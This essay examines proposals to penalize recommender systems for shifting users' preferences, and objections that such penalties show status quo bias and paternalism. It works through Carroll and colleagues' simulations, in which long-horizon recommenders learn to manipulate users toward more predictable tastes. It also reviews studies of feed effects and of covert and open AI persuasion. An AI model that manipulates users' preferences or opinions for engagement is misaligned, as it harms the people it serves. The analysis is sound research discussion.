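# Status quo bias and paternalism as objections to penalizing preference change

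## What it means to penalize a change in preferences

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, songs or posts, a user sees. It learns from what people click and watch, but what they watch can also change what they like. Some AI researchers have therefore proposed a shift penalty, a term in the training objective that lowers a system's score when it moves users' preferences away from some reference point. Critics object that the penalty shows status quo bias, favouring the present state only because it is the present one. They also call it paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices, without their consent, for their own good.

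The worry extends to chatbots. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) include emotional dependence on AI therapists and AI romantic partners among their examples of technology that shapes what people want. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed their penalty for recommenders, which record every choice a user makes.

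### How a recommender chooses

A large platform may hold billions of items. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes how the platform narrows these to a single feed. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast filter that needs little computation then picks out promising candidates, and a ranking model scores each one numerically for the user at that moment. A last pass reorders the list, for instance to avoid repetition.

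The ranking score usually represents a user's predicted reaction. In *RecoMind*, a paper from Pinterest, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of each possible reaction to an item, such as saving it, hiding it or leaving. The score is the sum of these probabilities, each weighted by how much that reaction matters. X, formerly Twitter, released its feed code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, that system also ranks posts by predicted engagement, which it estimates from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

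Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their behaviour without having to ask them. Industry has largely moved to revealed preferences, because ratings predicted behaviour less well. But behaviour can be ambiguous. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is waiting for test results. The results are reassuring and everyone moves on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. A person can finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it is true, and watch time looks much the same in each case. People also make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding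 What Users Want* (2022) models users who spend long sessions on a platform and get very little out of them.

In the mathematical models, a preference is a number for how much a person values one kind of thing over another at a given time, and a user is a list of such numbers, a vector. An item is a vector of the same length. If the items are films, as Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, put it, each position can stand for a genre or theme. Multiply the two lists position by position, add up the products, and the result is the user's affinity for the item. Carroll and colleagues call this quantity engagement:

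engagement = x · u

where x is the item vector and u the preference vector. Take Alice, a user who likes cooking (0.9) and mildly dislikes sport (−0.4). A pure cooking clip has a 1 in the cooking position and zeros elsewhere, so its engagement is 0.9. A pure sport clip scores −0.4.

Inferring preferences from choices requires a rule that connects them. Carroll and colleagues assume that the chance of picking an item grows with the exponential of β times its engagement, where β measures how predictably the person acts on a preference. If Alice is offered one clip of each kind and β is 1, she picks cooking about 79 times in 100. An engineer who sees those 79 choices and assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1.3 between her two tastes, while one who assumes β = 4 infers a gap of about 0.3 from the same record. This is an instance of a general result that Franklin and colleagues cite: without some normative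 assumption, observation cannot reveal both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it. The preferences that a penalty protects are therefore estimates that depend on an assumption about how people choose.

### Myopic and long-horizon training

A myopic system picks the item with the best predicted immediate response and ignores any effect on later interactions. A long-horizon system maximizes the total response over many interactions. Engineers usually build one with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The two differ in their discount factor, γ, which sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so only the immediate response counts at γ = 0, while at γ = 0.99 a response a hundred steps away still counts 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Carroll and colleagues used these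 two values for their myopic and long-horizon recommenders and otherwise trained both in the same way.

Companies have a commercial reason to look beyond the next click, because choosing each recommendation only for its immediate reward can make a feed narrow and repetitive. When Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a recommender to maximize reward over a whole session, first against a simulator and then in live tests on a video platform, the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81 percent. Optimizing beyond the session is harder, because a user's return next week is a rare, late signal and nobody can say for certain which recommendation caused it. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) address this by using earlier signals that correlate with later return, such as saves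 and deep browsing. Pinterest already uses their method to optimize long-term engagement in its home feed, search and notifications.

A recommender's horizon matters because it determines whether the system can gain by changing people's preferences. A myopic recommender takes Alice's tastes as given when it makes its next pick. For a long-horizon recommender, today's pick also affects the scores of later ones, and those scores may be higher if Alice's tastes change. Carroll and colleagues point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content exists for them or because strong tastes bring stronger reactions than weak ones. Training that rewards total engagement can then favour a recommender that shifts people towards those tastes, even if no engineer intended it. Myopic training removes that incentive, but a myopic system still influences people because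 it decides what they see every day.

### How harmless sessions add up

People tend to like things more as they become familiar, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns this effect into a simple rule in which a user's preference vector moves a fixed fraction of the way towards an item's vector each time the user sees that item. The paper's example is Alice, who is averse to sport.

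Suppose the fraction is one percent, and Alice's feed includes five sport clips every evening. After the first evening, her taste for sport has risen from −0.40 to −0.33, a change nobody would notice. It crosses zero on the seventh evening. After thirty evenings it is 0.69, and her taste for cooking has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2 because none of the clips sustained it, although a reviewer would not object to what the feed did on any single evening. This calculation leaves out everything else she watches.

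The one percent figure is an assumption. Curmei and colleagues do report an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, and each further exposure raised the attractiveness rating of the product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03. The effect is measurable, but looking at product shapes in a laboratory is very different from watching months of video. The result also depends on the rule assumed for how preferences change. If people adapt and return to a personal baseline, Alice will go back to disliking sport whatever she sees. Under the rule that Dean and Morgenstern use, people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike, so a month of football would make her dislike it more. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their formulas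 fit real platforms. The arithmetic shows that small changes can add up to large ones, but not how often they do.

Drift is preference change that builds up over many interactions. The recommender causes only some of it. If Alice moved in with a football fan that month, she might have become interested in sport anyway. An induced preference shift is a change that would not have happened without the system, so measuring one always means comparing what happened with what would have happened in the system's absence.

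Some engineers want to shift users' preferences. Research on "proactive recommendation" aims to lead users smoothly towards chosen topics while keeping them satisfied. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) lists relieving filter bubbles and placing advertisements better among the benefits of this approach. It also criticizes most earlier work for not making clear how the targets are chosen.

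### Building the penalty

Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, do not claim to know which preference shifts are good. They describe a few ways preferences could develop that they consider fairly safe, and treat large departures from these as suspect. Their method has four steps.

The first step is to learn how preferences change. The data record each slate, which is the list of items a user saw, and the item the user picked. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over that user's next preferences. The choice rule turns this distribution into a predicted pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real picks. The data never include the preferences themselves, so the network infers them as a hidden quantity that predicts the picks.

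The second step is to test a new recommender on the learned model before any real person uses it. The recommender offers a slate, the model draws a likely choice, both go into the simulated history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how the new recommender would change people's preferences.

The next step is to compare the user's preferences with a baseline, which is the preferences, or course of preferences, against which the shift is measured. Carroll and colleagues use two. The initial baseline is what the user preferred at the start, held fixed. They call it "very crude", since people's tastes change all the time even without software. So they add a second, the natural preference shift, which is the change the user would undergo without the system. Ideally this would be the path of a person who could see all available content and had full control over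 how their own tastes developed. Since no such person exists to supply data, Carroll and colleagues use a feed of random items instead.

The baseline is a random feed because it ignores what the user did before, so it cannot pursue a goal or exploit a weakness, and it gives the user a fair impression of what the catalogue contains. The learned model can also simulate a random feed, but it cannot learn to simulate life away from the platform, which produces no clicks. To estimate the natural path for a particular user, one network infers the person's likely initial preferences from their later choices, and another predicts how those preferences would change under the random feed. A random feed also changes people's preferences. If Alice had spent the month on 150 random clips from ten equally common topics, then under the one-percent rule her taste for sport would have risen from −0.4 to about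 zero and her taste for cooking would have fallen from 0.9 to about 0.3.

The distance from a baseline is a sum of differences in engagement. Each item the user picks under the new recommender contributes its engagement under the user's preferences at that time, minus its engagement under the baseline preferences. The sum is large when people enjoy things that their baseline selves would not have enjoyed. It is negative when their baseline selves would have liked the items better, so it is not a distance in the strict geometric sense.

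The last step is to subtract these distances from total engagement while training the recommender. Call the strength of the penalty a for the initial baseline and b for the natural one. Current engagement now occurs three times, once as the original reward and once inside each distance. Collecting the terms and dividing by 1 − a − b (with a and b adding up to less than 1) leaves the penalized objective, the average over simulated users of

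Σₜ [ xₜ · uₜ + v₁ (xₜ · u₀) + v₂ (xₜ · nₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ the user's current preferences, u₀ the initial ones and nₜ the natural ones. The weight v₁ equals a / (1 − a − b), and v₂ equals b / (1 − a − b). The subtraction is now a weighted sum of how much the user values the item now, how much they would have valued it at the start, and how much they would value it after a period with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally in their experiments, so v₁ = v₂ = 1, which corresponds to a penalty strength of one third for each baseline.

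For Alice at the end of her month of sport, the scores come out as follows.

| Preferences that score the clip | Sport clip | Cooking clip |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Initial | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Natural | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Total with v₁ = v₂ = 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Sport scores higher on current engagement alone. Cooking scores much higher under the penalized objective, although Alice would now rather watch sport. This result depends on the weights. With both at 0.1, sport totals 0.66 and cooking 0.32. The mathematics doesn't determine the weights, and Carroll and colleagues present the mixture as a way of hedging between several rough ideas of value. Engineers can train either a myopic or a long-horizon system on this objective. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, the long-horizon version kept users much closer to both baselines, but engagement was somewhat lower.

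### Objections and replies

Critics object that the penalty reflects status quo bias, since it treats earlier or undisturbed preferences as right merely because people had them or would have had them. They also argue that a system penalized when tastes change will tend to withhold the unfamiliar things through which people discover new tastes. They call the penalty paternalistic because designers, in choosing the baseline and the weights, decide which preferences are authentically a person's own.

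One reply is to penalize only certain mechanisms of change, such as deception, and not others, such as learning. Franklin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between permissible preference change and manipulation. Another is to allow changes that people opt into. Platforms already have some of the tools for this: Trattner notes that in October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests in their own words. A designer can also limit drift instead of forbidding it, as Kanwal and Tran propose by constraining how much a system may shift someone's preferences.

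## The case for a penalty

Supporters of a penalty start by pointing out that an engagement score depends on the preferences a user has when choosing, not on how the user came to have them. Equally keen watching gets the same score however those preferences developed. In the extreme case Carroll and colleagues describe, a system could completely overwrite what a person wants and still count as performing well, so long as the person stayed engaged.

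Carroll and colleagues also argue that a company can't stay neutral, because any recommender it chooses will have some influence on what people want. A company that trains on engagement alone has in effect set the penalty for changing someone's preferences to zero, which they think is too low.

### Why changing people can pay

The lack of a penalty would matter little if a system had nothing to gain by changing anyone's preferences. A system might gain if it is short of content that people already like. Suppose a platform has a suitable cooking clip for only half of Alice's picks, and nothing she cares about for the other half. Her taste for cooking is 0.9, so the platform earns an average of 0.45 per pick. It also has unlimited sport clips, for which her taste is −0.4. As before, suppose each sport clip moves that taste one percent of the way towards 1.

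If the platform now shows her only sport, it loses engagement on each of the first 34 picks. Then her taste for sport turns positive and keeps rising. After about 230 picks, or 46 evenings at five clips an evening, total engagement overtakes what cooking would have produced. After a year it is twice as high.

A myopic system would never start showing sport clips, because the first one scores −0.4. A long-horizon system might, if it discounts the future slowly enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, the early losses still outweigh the later gains, and cooking totals 45 against 30 for sport. At 0.999, sport totals 873 against 450 for cooking. Training can produce this behavior by trying long runs of sport on simulated or real users and reinforcing whatever raises the total.

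The penalized objective removes the gain in this example. It adds three scores with equal weights, based on Alice's current taste, her initial taste, and the taste she would have under a random feed of ten topics. A sport clip that she has come to enjoy fully scores 1 on the first, −0.4 on the second, and at most 0.1 on the third, for a total of at most 0.7. Serving her cooking half the time earns at least 0.95 per pick on the same three scores.

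Alice's tastes will change under a myopic system too. Suppose she also has a taste of 0.6 for history. A myopic system that always ranks cooking first shows her only cooking, and under the one-percent rule her taste for history falls to 0.13 after a month. A history clip would then score even further below a cooking clip than it did at the start, so the system would keep showing her cooking. Carroll and colleagues cite several earlier simulation studies in which systems without long-term goals influenced users in systematically undesirable ways. They therefore want designers to estimate how a recommender changes people's preferences, whatever its horizon.

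Their list of trusted shifts is short, and they admit that their measure will also catch harmless changes. The system is penalized as much for a welcome change that departs from both baselines as for a harmful one. They defend this as caution, and when they use the measure for evaluation, they treat a large departure as a reason to investigate. That defence works better for a measurement than for a training penalty, because a penalty discourages the change before anyone can look at the case and decide.

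### The 2022 simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. They represented preferences as directions on a circle, measured in degrees. If items and preferences are vectors of length 1, engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. An item that points the same way as the user's preference scores 1, one at a right angle scores 0, and one that points the opposite way scores −1. All the simulated users started with preferences near 130 degrees.

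The rule for how these users change comes from an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences. Each user predicts future slates from the slates so far, then moves towards preferences that would make the predicted slates more enjoyable, while trying not to give up too much of what they enjoy now. A recommender that keeps showing one kind of item therefore draws users towards it.

Carroll and colleagues also made some tastes yield more engagement than others by varying β, which measures how predictably a person acts on a preference. Around the circle, β has one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. If a slate has equal numbers of clips that score 1 and −1 for a user, a user with β = 1 picks a good clip 88 percent of the time, and average engagement is 0.76. At β = 4 the user almost never picks a bad clip, and the average is very nearly 1. A recommender therefore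 gains by moving users toward the two peaks, where they behave more predictably, and the peaks become attractors.

In the first version of the test, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, choosing among six mixes of content. Carroll and colleagues computed the scores with full knowledge of how these users' preferences change, and averaged them over 1,000 runs.

| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
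|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and gathered users into one small region of the circle, far from where they began. That region appears to be around 270 degrees, where people were most predictable. For someone at 130 degrees, a clip aimed at 270 scores −0.77, while a clip aimed at 80 scores 0.64. A push towards 80 would therefore have left the value under initial preferences well above zero, but the actual figure was −0.08. The myopic recommender moved users the same way, though much less. Under the random feed, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other attractor.

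The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Compared with an ordinary myopic system, which scored 5.71, the penalized recommender's engagement was only about 8 percent lower. The size of the loss therefore depends on what the company would otherwise have deployed, and it is larger for a company that already optimizes for long-term engagement.

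The penalty raised the myopic recommender's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. There is little reason to expect the same result elsewhere, because a myopic system maximizes the penalized score one step at a time without accounting for how users' tastes will change. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

The gap between the sums, 16.05 against 6.33, is less decisive than it looks, because the penalized recommender trained on exactly these three terms, with equal weights, and so was likely to do better on them. Carroll and colleagues use the same sum when they rate the unpenalized long-horizon recommender 35 percent worse than the myopic one. The ranking holds only if one already accepts that initial and natural preferences should count. If only what users currently enjoy counts, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender is the best of the four and its penalized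 version is the worst.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. The simulation therefore supports the conditional claim that if some tastes are more profitable than others and a recommender can move people towards them, ordinary training will teach it to do so. The 7.49 figure does not indicate how often real platforms meet these conditions.

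The simulation also cannot test the objections to the penalty, because it had no users for whom change was good. A user at 130 degrees might have tastes that make them miserable and be happier at 270, but the two baseline scores would count the move as a loss. The simulated users could even be read as people who adapt because it suits them, since the rule has them choose preferences that they expect to satisfy more easily. Engagement is the only measure in the table that could show whether moving left them better off. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the ethical use of recommenders at scale requires active steps to measure and penalize such shifts, but this evidence makes a much stronger case for measuring them than for penalizing them.

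### When the model of users is only an estimate

A real company would not know its users' true preferences, so the second version of the test used the learned model instead. Carroll and colleagues recorded 10,000 ten-step trajectories of simulated users interacting with a mixture of recommenders, using 7,500 to train the model and 2,500 to check it. They then trained new recommenders against the model alone and scored them on the simulated users it was meant to imitate.

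The penalty still worked as intended. The long-horizon recommender reached an engagement of 5.48 and a sum of 15.52 with the penalty, compared with 6.40 and 3.36 without it. Engagement was only 14 percent lower here, mostly because the unpenalized system did less well when it trained on an imperfect copy of its users.

The model was less reliable at evaluating recommenders. When Carroll and colleagues used it to score the unpenalized recommender from the first test, it estimated values of 1.28 under initial preferences and 2.05 under natural preferences. The true values were −0.08 and −1.09. It also estimated the sum at 8.91 instead of 6.33. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, which is enough for a company choosing between two systems. But an auditor using it to check whether a single system was harming people would have got the wrong sign on both measures meant to detect that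 harm.

A real designer will also get the choice rule somewhat wrong. Carroll and colleagues tried a mistaken rule and found that estimates of preferences remained close to the best achievable, but the model became worse at predicting picks. Engineers can observe picks, so they could use bad predictions as a warning that the rule needs work. Still, the simulated users changed only through what they expected to see next. Real people also change their beliefs about the world, and Carroll and colleagues expect that modeling them would require much more, and more varied, data.

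### What feeds do to political opinions

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that recommenders do the damage people attribute to them. In an Alignment Forum discussion, apparently from about 2021, Shah finds the most widely read arguments about addiction and filter bubbles unconvincing. Many of the supposed problems existed before recommenders did. Shah also thinks a podcast interviewer was right to ask why WhatsApp, which has no recommender, has bad outcomes too. Companies may have changed their products because of public pressure, which doesn't prove that the public was right.

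One commenter answered with the incentive argument itself, saying that companies invest billions in reinforcement learning to keep people on their platforms and that this alone should cause concern. Shah replied that this was enough reason to raise the hypothesis but not to believe it, and that the available data seemed to count against it. Shah trusts even medium-quality data over armchair theory on a question this complicated. Carroll and colleagues conceded part of Shah's point in 2022, when they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

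For some time the best experiments supported Shah's position. In a large study with Meta during the 2020 US election, researchers turned off Facebook's algorithm for some users and found no measurable effect on those users' political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's summary. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes another experiment on Meta's platforms, in which people saw less from politically like-minded sources. The researchers had predicted that this would reduce polarized and extreme attitudes, but it did not.

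A later experiment on X complicates this. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

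Switching the algorithm off did not undo these effects. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, this was because people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. The Meta studies may have missed a similar lasting effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that those studies could not determine whether early exposure had already changed people. An experiment that turns a feed off after years of use may find no effect either because the feed has none or because it changed people before the experiment began.

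The same asymmetry makes a baseline harder to find. A platform cannot learn what users would have been like without its algorithm simply by turning the algorithm off. Carroll and colleagues' method instead infers a user's initial preferences from later choices. On X, that inference would have to account for the algorithm's influence on which accounts the user follows.

The X experiment provides some of the data Shah asked for, since it shows that a deployed feed can change people. It doesn't confirm the incentive argument. Engagement and conservative opinion both rose, but users may not have become easier to satisfy, and the algorithm may not have gained from the political change. The shift may only reflect which posts the algorithm favoured in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on which party people identified with. Opinions on current issues moved by a few percentage points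 over seven weeks, which is a real effect but far smaller than the wholesale movement of users in the simulation.

Experiments that alter the ranking itself test the mechanism more directly. In one, researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's cooperation. Moving hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up made people feel colder towards the other side, and moving them down made them feel warmer. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes that experiment and adds another, in which rankings updated as participants made choices. A ranking that combined personalization with a reward for engagement produced more polarized audiences and more consumption of extreme content than a neutral ranking. This is the best evidence here for a feedback loop between what people choose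 and what they are shown, but it comes from a controlled experiment, and many other factors are at work on a live platform.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on consenting users in the field, four designed to reduce polarization and one to increase knowledge of the news. Of ten outcomes the researchers had named in advance, three changed significantly: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and active time. Mental health, political knowledge and support for partisan violence were among the seven that did not. The project presents its rankings as a way to reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement. If that holds up, the 30 percent loss in the 2022 simulation does not show how much engagement a gentler feed must lose. But these rankings were themselves attempts to change people, and they reduced polarization by choosing different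 content, without any penalty on how far a person's views moved.

### Opinions, behaviour and preferences

Most of this evidence is about political opinions, but the penalty concerns preferences. An opinion is a view about some question, such as whether an investigation is fair, and behaviour is what a person does, such as following an account or giving money. Opinions, behaviour and preferences can each change without the others. If Alice learns that a cooking channel's recipes for preserving food are unsafe, her opinion of the channel will change and she will stop picking its clips, but she will like cooking as much as before.

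Carroll and colleagues' network would receive only the record that Alice had stopped picking the clips, and might well estimate that her taste for cooking had fallen. The penalty would then apply to the recommender for showing her the warning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that what they call a preference does not capture long-term preferences well. So a record of clicks can suggest a change of preference when only a belief has changed. An experiment on opinions can likewise show that people are open to influence without showing that their preferences changed.

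Research on chatbots has measured both opinions and behaviour. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. Much of the advantage came from producing more information faster, and after coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. In a final study, the AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

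People donated, so they did more than report a new view to please a researcher. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on what people did after talking to an AI. It warns against inferring behaviour from opinion, because effects on the two may be only weakly correlated. If so, the many studies that measured only attitudes don't show which methods change what people do. Neither result shows a change in preference, since a donor may already have cared about children and lacked only a reason to give that day.

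Drift also depends on how long each effect lasts, because small effects add up to a large change only if they fade more slowly than new ones arrive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the change in opinion after a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. That is durable by the standards of persuasion research, but more than half of the change had gone. If 40 percent survives each month and a person has one such conversation every month, the effects add up to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 and so on, which levels off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation.

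People in these experiments knew they were discussing a political question, in a conversation researchers had arranged. A penalty on drift instead targets influence that people do not notice while they use a system for something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to that. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

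Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are 1 and 21 percentage points. At that rate, covert persuasion would take about 85 weeks to match one open conversation, and it might never do so if the effect faded along the way. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users to sit through an argument.

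Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking for effects in the world. If every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use a persuader better than the best humans, Tadepalli argues, the results should be visible, and they aren't. This argument is weaker than the experiment, since a shift of a point or two spread over millions of people would be hard to see. Together, though, they make it difficult to cite laboratory persuasion as evidence that everyday chatbot use is changing people on a large scale. Shah made a related distinction, confident that people could eventually build effective tools for persuasion if they tried, and doubting only that optimizing for engagement has similar effects by accident.

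There are two reasons not to extend the result of Velez and colleagues too far. First, their chatbot argued against what people already thought, and only when one topic arose. A system that gains by making people easier to satisfy has no incentive to push where they resist most, and it can influence them in every interaction. Second, the experiment measured an opinion about economic policy, which people may hold more firmly than a taste for one kind of video over another. The result gives good grounds to doubt large covert effects on political views, but it is only suggestive about tastes.

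### Preferences on a deployed platform

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for changes in preference on a real commercial platform, using public Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The study tested the theory that companies have a reason to make it harder for customers to change what they like, because predictable customers are more profitable. This is close to the incentive in the 2022 simulation. Rystrøm used a measure called "Barrier-to-Exit", which Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) developed on a film-rating site in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*. It is meant to capture how much effort people must make before a system recognizes that their preferences have changed.

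The calculation begins with a score for each reader and each category, such as thrillers. Rystrøm adds up the reader's ratings in a given period, weighting each by how well the book fits the category. The average of recent scores, plus and minus two standard deviations, gives a band of normal behaviour for that reader. A reader counts as having changed preference when the score goes from above the band to below it. The barrier is then

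Barrier-to-Exit = Σₜ cₜ

where cₜ is the score in period t, and the sum covers the periods between those two crossings in which the score lay inside the band. Someone who drops thrillers abruptly has a low barrier. Someone who goes on giving them middling attention for a long time has a high one.

Rystrøm started with about 51 million ratings and kept only readers who had rated more than 20 books and had changed a preference by this definition, which left just over 50,000. A statistical model of the trend over time controlled for how active each reader was and for differences between readers and between categories. The barrier grew by about 1.8 percent a year, which compounds to roughly 43 percent over the twenty years.

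Rystrøm cautions that this is no "smoking gun". Amazon's recommender probably learns more from purchases and browsing than from ratings, and only Amazon could connect the ratings to what each customer saw. The few observations from the early years have a large influence on the trend. The readers in the sample are also unusually active, so the result may not hold for others.

The design also lacks a comparison group without a recommender. Amazon's catalogue and the kind of people who review books both changed greatly over those two decades, and either change could have raised the barrier. The measure leaves out everyone who never crossed the band, so any readers whom the recommender kept entirely to their old tastes would be missing from the data.

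Even taken at face value, the growth in the barrier would be evidence of lock-in, in which a system holds people to earlier preferences when those preferences have changed or would have changed. The simulated recommender instead moved people away from their initial preferences. A penalty measured from natural preferences could in principle discourage both, because the baseline for a reader who would have tired of thrillers also shifts away from thrillers. A penalty measured from initial preferences would discourage only movement away from them, and would reward a bookshop for continuing to offer that reader thrillers.

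## The objection that penalties favour existing tastes

Carroll and colleagues, who proposed the shift penalty, anticipated this objection in their 2022 paper. They write that they do not want a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences static, which they expect from one that only minimizes the distance from initial preferences. They added the natural baseline and hedged between several scores partly for this reason. Critics can answer that the mixture still penalizes a new taste for being new, though less strongly.

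The objection is that penalizing preference change reflects status quo bias. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated this bias in 1988 by asking people to imagine that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. They told only some participants that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost next to nothing. An option was much more popular when it was presented as the existing investment.

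*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) retells this experiment and counts a preference for the status quo as bias only when it is irrational. It also describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60 percent chose to keep it and 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 percent chose to keep their unreliable service and 6 percent chose the reliable one. Unless the two groups had very different needs, many of these customers mistook the service they were used to for the better one.

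### A listener who could come to love jazz

Suppose a listener values pop at 1.0 and jazz at 0.2. Over some months, a feed that includes jazz would lower pop to 0.6 and raise jazz to 1.2. A random feed would change the values to 0.9 for pop and 0.4 for jazz, so those are the listener's natural preferences. The designer gives the initial and natural preferences the same weight, v, as baselines. The current score for jazz is 1.2, its value after the feed that includes jazz, and the current score for pop is 1.0, its value after a feed of only pop.

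| Preferences that score the song | Jazz | Pop |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Initial | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Natural | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.2 + 0.6v | 1.0 + 1.9v |

Without a penalty, jazz has a higher total than pop. Pop has the higher total once the penalty weight v exceeds 0.2 / 1.3, or about 0.15. The 2022 simulation used a weight of 1, more than six times that threshold. At that weight, jazz totals 1.8 and pop 2.9. The listener would have to enjoy jazz at 2.3, over twice as much as they ever enjoyed pop, before a system trained on this objective gained anything by introducing it.

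Nothing in the example suggests that jazz harms the listener, who ends up enjoying what they hear more than before. The penalties count against jazz only because the listener did not like it at the start and would not have come to like it much from a random feed. If the same person had started with the second set of tastes, the initial baseline would have favoured jazz over pop by 1.2 to 0.6. The result depends on the starting point, as it did for the electricity customers.

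A defender might say that this shows only that the weight is too high, since at v = 0.1 jazz wins by 1.26 to 1.19. But the sums would be the same if "jazz" stood for conspiracy videos and "pop" for ordinary news. Any weight low enough to let the listener discover jazz would therefore also let a system turn a news reader into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this point with two cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Three of the researchers who proposed the 2022 penalty, including Carroll, also wrote this paper. In the first case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates that at −100, but he would rate it at 100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. In the second case, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates the nudge at −100, and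 energized Diana rates it at 100. The two cases have the same options, the same ratings and the same possible changes in the person.

Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. This is a problem for every general scoring rule, and maximizing engagement alone does badly on Bob, because converting him increases engagement over more than a couple of steps. The example therefore gives no reason to drop the penalty, but it does show that a penalty cannot protect people from bad changes without also obstructing good ones that look the same in the data.

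### Lock-in

Keeping jazz out of a feed is a mild fault, but lock-in can be much worse. Ord and others had used "value lock-in" for the possibility that advanced AI could fix the values of whole societies in place. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues applied the idea to a single person whose preferences a system "unnaturally" keeps the same while they use it.

Lock-in is easiest to see under an objective that scores everything by initial preferences:

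Σₜ R₀(t)

where R₀(t) is how the person, as they were at the start, would rate what happens at step t. The penalized objective from 2022 turns into this one as a, the strength of the penalty for the initial baseline, approaches 1 and the other two scores lose their weight.

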